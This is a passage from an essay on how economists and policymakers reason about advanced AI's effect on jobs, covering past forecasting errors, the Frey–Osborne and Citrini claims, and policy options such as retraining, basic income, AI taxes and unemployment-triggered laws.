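Critics replied that economists are familiar with markets that keep changing. A market can balance supply and demand every day while the price falls and sales grow for decades. They also expected shortages of chips and electricity to slow growth. Byrnes answered that firms, or the AIs themselves, would redesign products to avoid scarce parts, and that there is plenty of open land for solar panels. He agreed that growth couldn't be infinite. By then both sides were supposing AGI and arguing about how fast supply could expand, which is an ordinary economic question.

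Another objection was that economists leave out company-founding AI because they don't expect to see it, not because of their textbooks. Byrnes had no quarrel with people who say that AGI would have wild consequences but don't expect it soon. His complaint was about people who treat it as a contradiction in terms and politely assume he must mean something weaker. One of his examples is the economist Daron Acemoglu, whose ten-year forecast, Byrnes says, assumes that AI won't go far beyond today's language models. Byrnes thinks the assumption is fine but important enough to belong in the first sentence.

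That is good advice for anybody who writes about AI, but it does not show that economics courses are to blame. Critics pointed out that scepticism about superintelligence is normal throughout universities, and Byrnes agreed that computer scientists and neuroscientists make similar mistakes. Some economists told him he had described their colleagues exactly. Nobody seems to have compared people before and after they studied economics, and those who choose the subject may already have been sceptical.

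The charge is wrong as a description of the whole profession. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) sets out a framework meant to cover everything from gradual automation to "complete human labor obsolescence". Restrepo takes AGI as a premise. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave forecasts, perhaps too cautious ones, for what would happen if AI progressed rapidly, even though most thought that unlikely.

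### Premises that once looked unrealistic

Calling a premise "unrealistic" is a judgement about probability, and we can check how accurate such judgements have been. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament that asked superforecasters and AI experts when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians.

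The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. In July 2025, systems built by OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six problems, enough for a gold medal. One surprise doesn't prove that the 2.3% estimate was foolish, but the superforecasters also underestimated progress on other tests of AI, and by more than the experts did.

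Someone who said in 2022 that AI of this quality was too far off to discuss would have had to reconsider within three years. People who say the same of more capable AI today should be less sure, and so should governments that use the claim as a reason not to plan. But we can infer little from AI's success at mathematics about what will happen to clerks when more capable AI arrives. That success is also compatible with McCrory's figures. AI improved much faster than these forecasters expected, and unemployment stayed at about 4%.

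Three years is also a short record. Simon's 1965 prediction was far too optimistic, and progress could slow again. The record justifies giving very capable AI a higher probability than sceptics did in 2022, but not treating it as certain.

### Mistaking a conditional for a prediction

People who worry about AI can also misread a hypothetical, taking "if this happened" to mean "this will happen". The best-known example is the reading of a figure from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, which found that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of computerisation.

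For "The Future of Employment" (2013), Carl Frey and Michael Osborne asked machine learning researchers whether computer-controlled equipment could do all the tasks in each of 70 occupations, given enough data. They then trained a statistical model on those answers and on how much each occupation relied on skills such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable, and 47% of US workers were in occupations that scored above 70%.

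Frey and Osborne's figure of 47% was about what machines would be able to do, "perhaps a decade or two" later. They wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs firms would actually automate, which would depend on wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance. Many news reports nevertheless announced that robots were going to take 47% of jobs, and people have since cited low unemployment to show that Frey and Osborne were wrong, though it can't show what machines are able to do. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn raised a better objection in 2016. They looked at the tasks individual workers do instead of treating everyone in an occupation alike, and estimated that 9% of jobs in rich countries were at high risk.

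On 22 February 2026 the firm Citrini Research published an essay that described a near-future economic crisis as if it had already happened. In the central passage, which Ingram quotes, companies need fewer workers because AI has improved, laid-off workers spend less, and the pressure on profits pushes companies to invest in more AI, which improves again. Citrini called this an "intelligence displacement spiral" with "no natural brake".

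The essay shook the stock market on Monday, according to PYMNTS's *White House Economist Rejects AI Doomsday Fears*. Share prices can fall without anybody expecting the crisis it describes, because a share price is an unconditional judgement that weighs every possible future by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investors had put the chance of such a crisis at 2% and thought it would cut share values by 40%. If the essay persuaded them that the chance was really 5%, prices should fall by 3% of 40%, or 1.2%. A fall in the market therefore doesn't prove that investors mistook a story for a forecast, though some may have, since imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, as Carroll found with voters in 1976.

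Bloomberg asked Pierre Yared, then acting chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, which Furman used to run, for his view. PYMNTS's headline indicates that he rejected the essay's fears. An official in that position has good reason to calm the markets. But he could have meant that AI wouldn't replace so many workers, or that the economy would cope if it did, and those call for different preparations.

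An economist who accepts Citrini's premise can still ask what would stop the spiral. Laid-off workers would spend less, but the firms' owners would have more money, and cheaper products would leave everyone else with more to spend. The Federal Reserve could cut interest rates, and Congress could send people cheques, as it did in 2020. The spiral would continue only if the extra spending from all of this were less than the amount the workers had cut. Korinek and colleagues left these effects on spending out of their model, so even their extreme scenario doesn't show whether the spiral would continue.

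## How the choice of AI labour policy depends on the premise

Korinek and colleagues' model also "leaves out policy responses", according to a warning in the online version quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). The 11.9% unemployment in their extreme scenario is therefore what might happen if Congress did nothing new.

What Congress should do depends on the scenario. If AI slowly shrinks a few occupations, the people who lose their jobs need help finding other work. If AI can also do most of the work they could retrain for, they need an income. The table is a rough guide to the main options, and its times are estimates counted from when Congress passes a law.

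| Measure | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Useful on a small scale | Useful on a large scale | Useful while there are jobs to train for | One to three years |
| Wage insurance | Worth a trial | Useful | Useful only to people who find work | One to two years |
| Stronger unemployment insurance | Useful | Useful | Useful, but people exhaust it | Years, because of old computers |
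| Job guarantee | Hard to justify | Perhaps in the worst-hit places | Stronger case | Months for simple work |
| Universal basic income | Hard to justify | Hard to justify | Strong case if wages collapse | Weeks for cheques, years for a new tax |
| Taxes on AI or capital | Low rates at most | Low rates | Needed as wages shrink | One to two years |

### How the measures work

Karger and colleagues asked participants about a retraining scheme that would give displaced workers up to $25,000 a year for up to two years. Someone who enrolled might take two years to finish, and by then AI might do the new job too. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Tawil (2026) notes that the benefits of one important American programme faded, partly because the skills it taught became obsolete. Technical courses seem to raise wages more than courses in sales or services, but technical jobs are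 among the most exposed to AI. According to Anthropic (2026), short programmes connected to particular employers have done better than traditional government retraining.

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone who has lost a job takes a worse-paid one, so it can't help anyone whom no employer will hire. Karger and colleagues cite research finding that an American scheme for workers displaced by foreign trade shortened spells of unemployment by almost four months, raised total earnings by more than $18,000 per worker, and paid for itself. Anthropic adds that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

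Unemployment insurance already exists, but many states run it on old computer systems that took months to deliver emergency extensions during the pandemic. NELP's *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026) reports that new weekly claims jumped from 211,000 to 6.6 million, by which time it was too late for sweeping reform. *Congress Is Doing Little to Prepare for Potential A.I. Job Losses* (Casselman, 2026) reports that benefits last up to 26 weeks in most states, and that labour experts doubt they would cover many of the workers most at risk from AI.

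A job guarantee can start quickly if the work is simple. In the winter of 1933–34 the Civil Works Administration, a New Deal agency, hired about four million people in roughly two months. Finding useful permanent work for that many people is much harder, and would be even harder if AI could do the same work for less money.

The government can also send cheques quickly, as in 2020, when the US Treasury began sending them within weeks of Congress's approval. But a basic income of $1,000 a month for roughly 240 million adult citizens would cost about $2.9 trillion a year, or nearly a tenth of the economy. The version in the survey relies on a 15% value-added tax, which the United States would have to create from scratch.

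Taxing AI directly would be easier to set up. AI companies already count tokens, the small units of text that their models process, to bill customers. The survey's alternative, a tax on the electricity AI uses, would require every data centre above one megawatt to install certified meters. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) describes a proposal by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood in which the choice of tax depends on the scenario. A token tax suits an economy where people still do most of the consumption. If AI systems came to use much of what the economy produces, a tax on computing hardware might work better.

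The slowest measure is to give people investment accounts whose value grows with the economy. At a return of 5% a year, $1,000 becomes $1,158 after three years and $2,653 after twenty. Anthropic therefore recommends starting the accounts before any disruption is visible, and admits that they won't help people who lose their jobs soon.

### What economists and the public support

Karger and colleagues asked whether the United States should adopt each of six policies. They also asked how each policy alone would change labour force participation in 2030, both overall and if AI progress was rapid. The effects below are economists' median forecasts, in percentage points.

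| Policy | Economists in favour | Public in favour | Effect overall | Effect if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 71.8% | 78.5% | +0.5 | +1 |
| Stronger unemployment insurance | 62.3% | 64.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Large federal spending on AI development | 55.8% | 44.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Universal basic income | 37.4% | 47.9% | −2 | −2 |
| Tax on AI's electricity use | 30.5% | 55.2% | 0 | 0 |
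| Job guarantee | 13.7% | 57.1% | +1 | +2 |

Retraining would raise participation by one percentage point, or about 2.76 million people. That is small compared with the seven-point fall that economists expected by 2050 under rapid progress. But it would make up the difference between their forecasts for 2030, which were 61% overall and 60% with rapid progress, without any of these policies.

Economists' policy preferences didn't depend only on how they expected each policy to affect participation. They expected a job guarantee to raise participation by twice as much as retraining if progress was rapid, yet hardly any of them wanted one. In written comments on the guarantee, they complained about unproductive work, and one called it "expensive make-work". Most supported stronger unemployment insurance even though they expected it to do nothing for participation or growth, and some valued it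 for stabilising society.

Opposition to a basic income also fits the economists' central forecasts. The median economist expected the typical household to earn about $93,000 in 2050, adjusted for inflation, and $100,000 if AI progress was rapid. Someone who expects those incomes can suppose rapid progress and still see no need to send everybody $1,000 a month.

Retraining is a worse fit at the pessimistic end of the economists' forecasts, where labour force participation falls to 45.5%. Even in their median forecast for rapid progress, workers' share of income drops from about 55% to 45% by 2050, and retraining does little to change who owns the computers. Several economists said that workforce programmes might be overwhelmed in that scenario, and some participants thought a basic income would become inevitable. An economist who takes these possibilities seriously could oppose a basic income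 today and still want officials to work out how they would pay for one.

The survey can't show how many economists hold that view, or whether expecting powerful AI sooner makes people want different policies, because its questions about support for each policy didn't specify a scenario. Researchers could test the effect of expectations by telling one randomly chosen group to suppose rapid progress by 2030 and another to suppose slow progress, then asking both about the same policies.

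The public's answers suggest that the premise may matter less to the choice of policy than expected. Ordinary Americans made forecasts much like the economists', but were four times as likely to support a job guarantee. They may trust the government more to run one, worry less about its cost, or place more value on having a job. Changing their minds about how fast AI will improve wouldn't resolve these differences.

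### Plans for more than one scenario

In a report for Carnegie, Tawil looks for measures that people with very different expectations of AI could accept. He describes three groups: the alarmed, who expect AI to replace much white-collar work within about a decade; the patient, who expect change over several decades; and the excited, who expect AI to create more work than it destroys. Tawil thinks all three could support trials of wage insurance and short training programmes, as well as better data. The main federal survey currently records only whether firms use AI, not how much or for what.

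These proposals are sensible and cheap, but they would leave the country underprepared if people alarmed about AI's effect on jobs turned out to be right, because a trial covers few people. Tawil intends the trials to expand later, so their value in a crisis depends on how fast officials could expand them. The report's recommendations to policymakers, companies and researchers are not binding.

The open letter that Stanford's Digital Economy Lab released in July 2026 asks for even less. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that more than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates. In four sentences, the letter warns that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", that this could cause large-scale job losses or big gains in living standards, and that leaders must build institutions to steer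 it. The word "may" lets people sign whether they think such AI is likely or only possible. But the letter names no policy, cost or deadline, so someone who wants a basic income and someone who wants only better statistics could both sign it without compromising.

Anthropic has been more specific. Its 2025 post grouped nine ideas by how severe the disruption might be, but cautioned that they weren't necessarily the company's own positions. The framework it published in June 2026 makes recommendations:

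- **At about 5% unemployment:** investment accounts, wage insurance, training grants, and tax credits for firms that move workers into new roles instead of dismissing them.
- **At about 10%:** longer unemployment benefits, help for the hardest-hit industries, and payments to people whose benefits have run out. Anthropic would also support rules to slow the pace at which firms replace workers, provided they applied to every firm.
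- **Above historical peaks:** lasting income support, paid for by new taxes. Anthropic lists candidates, including a basic income and taxes on AI use, but says it isn't ready to advocate any of them.

The framework is vaguest about the scenario in which the government would need the most money. It does explain why the plans can't simply be combined. Tax credits for keeping staff make sense in a temporary slump, but could do harm if most people needed an income that didn't depend on a job. In that case, Anthropic would expect to phase out some of the earlier measures.

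None of this obliges the government to act, and it obliges Anthropic to do very little. The company says it is willing to pay its "fair share" of tax but gives no figure. Its firmest promise, which Fortune (2026) reported the same month, is an initial $200 million for research on AI's economic effects.

### Laws with triggers

A legislature can also write the premise into law as a condition. For example, a law could extend unemployment benefits once the unemployment rate passes a certain level. Legislators can vote for it without agreeing on whether the rate will ever get that high, and the government pays for the extension only if it does.

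The United States has had such a law since 1970. It extends unemployment benefits in states where unemployment is high, but its triggers can act late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. A Senate bill, the *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025*, would revise the triggers. The bill would work the same way whether AI or something else had caused the unemployment.

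In August 2026 three House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, introduced a bill to tax large AI companies, with rising unemployment as the trigger for higher rates. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever was higher, while unemployment was 5% or less. The money would create jobs in areas such as construction and child care. Collecting a small tax now would set up the system needed to collect a larger one later. But the rates would also rise in a recession that had nothing to do with AI. The bill would bind companies immediately if it passed, but so far the House has referred it to committees.

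*AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports that Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii drafted a plan for an "automatic, whole of government response" if unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two consecutive quarters. That wait is long enough that a person who lost a job at the start would have used up 26 weeks of benefits by the time the response began.

Unemployment may also be the wrong thing to measure, because it misses people who give up looking for work and people who keep their jobs on much lower pay. Even the 11.9% unemployment in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario is below the peak of nearly 15% in April 2020. Anthropic's third tier would therefore not begin, although workers' share of income would have fallen by a quarter, which is the problem its new taxes are meant to address. Anthropic also advises governments to watch participation, wages and workers' share of income. A better trigger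 would include at least one of these, such as participation among people aged 25 to 54, few of whom have retired.

Most of the other bills in Congress would gather information or pay for training. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on AI and work between March 2025 and March 2026. One of them, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, has sponsors from both parties and would track layoffs in which AI played a substantial part. CQ Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reports that experts told a Senate subcommittee in July that AI was more likely to change people's tasks than to cause mass unemployment. Better data would help whether or not the experts are right.

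We can't tell from these bills how much legislation has been lost because politicians refused the premise, since most bills fail whatever their subject. A senator who opposes a token tax may accept that AI could replace most clerks and still think the tax is a bad response. To measure the effect of refusal, researchers would have to ask legislators what policies they would want if AI became that capable, and compare the answers with their votes.

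### Objections to planning for extreme cases

Planning for very capable AI could distract from the harm AI does now. The economist Daron Acemoglu made a version of this argument in the *Washington Post* in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* replied that he was reasoning from "AI is dangerous now" to "it can't be dangerous later". That inference is bad, but legislators have limited time, so attention to one danger can still take attention from another even if both are real.

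Helping workers now and preparing for future job losses from AI often require the same policies. Equitable Growth, an economic research organisation, points out that most unemployment benefits exclude entry-level workers, the group whose employment has fallen furthest behind in occupations exposed to AI. It wants Congress to close that gap before the next shock, whatever causes it. The objection to planning for a hypothetical is much stronger against measures that would be useful only in an extreme scenario.

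Acemoglu has also questioned whose interests the industry's predictions serve. In a debate reprinted in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he says that the interests of AI leaders are "rather different from those of American workers". Talk of enormous disruption can make a company's product sound powerful and leave governments to pay for the damage. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from AI models, which he says is against his own economic interest. Suggesting a tax commits him to little, so a better test will be whether AI companies support a bill that would tax them. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered when Osmonbekov asked whether they backed the taxes now before Congress.

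People can distrust AI companies and still reason from their premise. Acemoglu argues that if AI is even half as important as people say, democratic institutions should decide its direction instead of leaving it to experts. He takes the industry's claim as a supposition and reaches a conclusion that many in the industry would dislike.

Acting early can have drawbacks too. Acemoglu would confine AI to uses known to be safe. The economist Joshua Gans replies that this would discourage experiments and leave them to a few organisations, and that most people would never have had the AI tools they now use. He would rather deal with harms as they appear. That works for harms the government can respond to quickly, but less well for unemployment, as people found in 2020 when they waited months for their benefits.

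The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Tawil places among the patient, expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They found that AI became only modestly more reliable over nearly two years in which its capabilities advanced rapidly. If they are right, high taxes or strict limits on AI today would hold back a useful technology to prevent a crisis that isn't coming. People in this camp generally favour better data and targeted repairs to the safety net, which the alarmed would also need first.

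But how patient to be depends on facts that change quickly. In April Tawil cited the Remote Labor Index, a test that gives AI real freelance projects, as evidence for the patient view. The best system had completed 4.17% of the projects to a professional standard. In November Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest model. Test results may not carry over to workplaces, and firms may still adopt AI slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But the score rose tenfold in eight months, and a trial of wage insurance that began in April would not yet have produced results.
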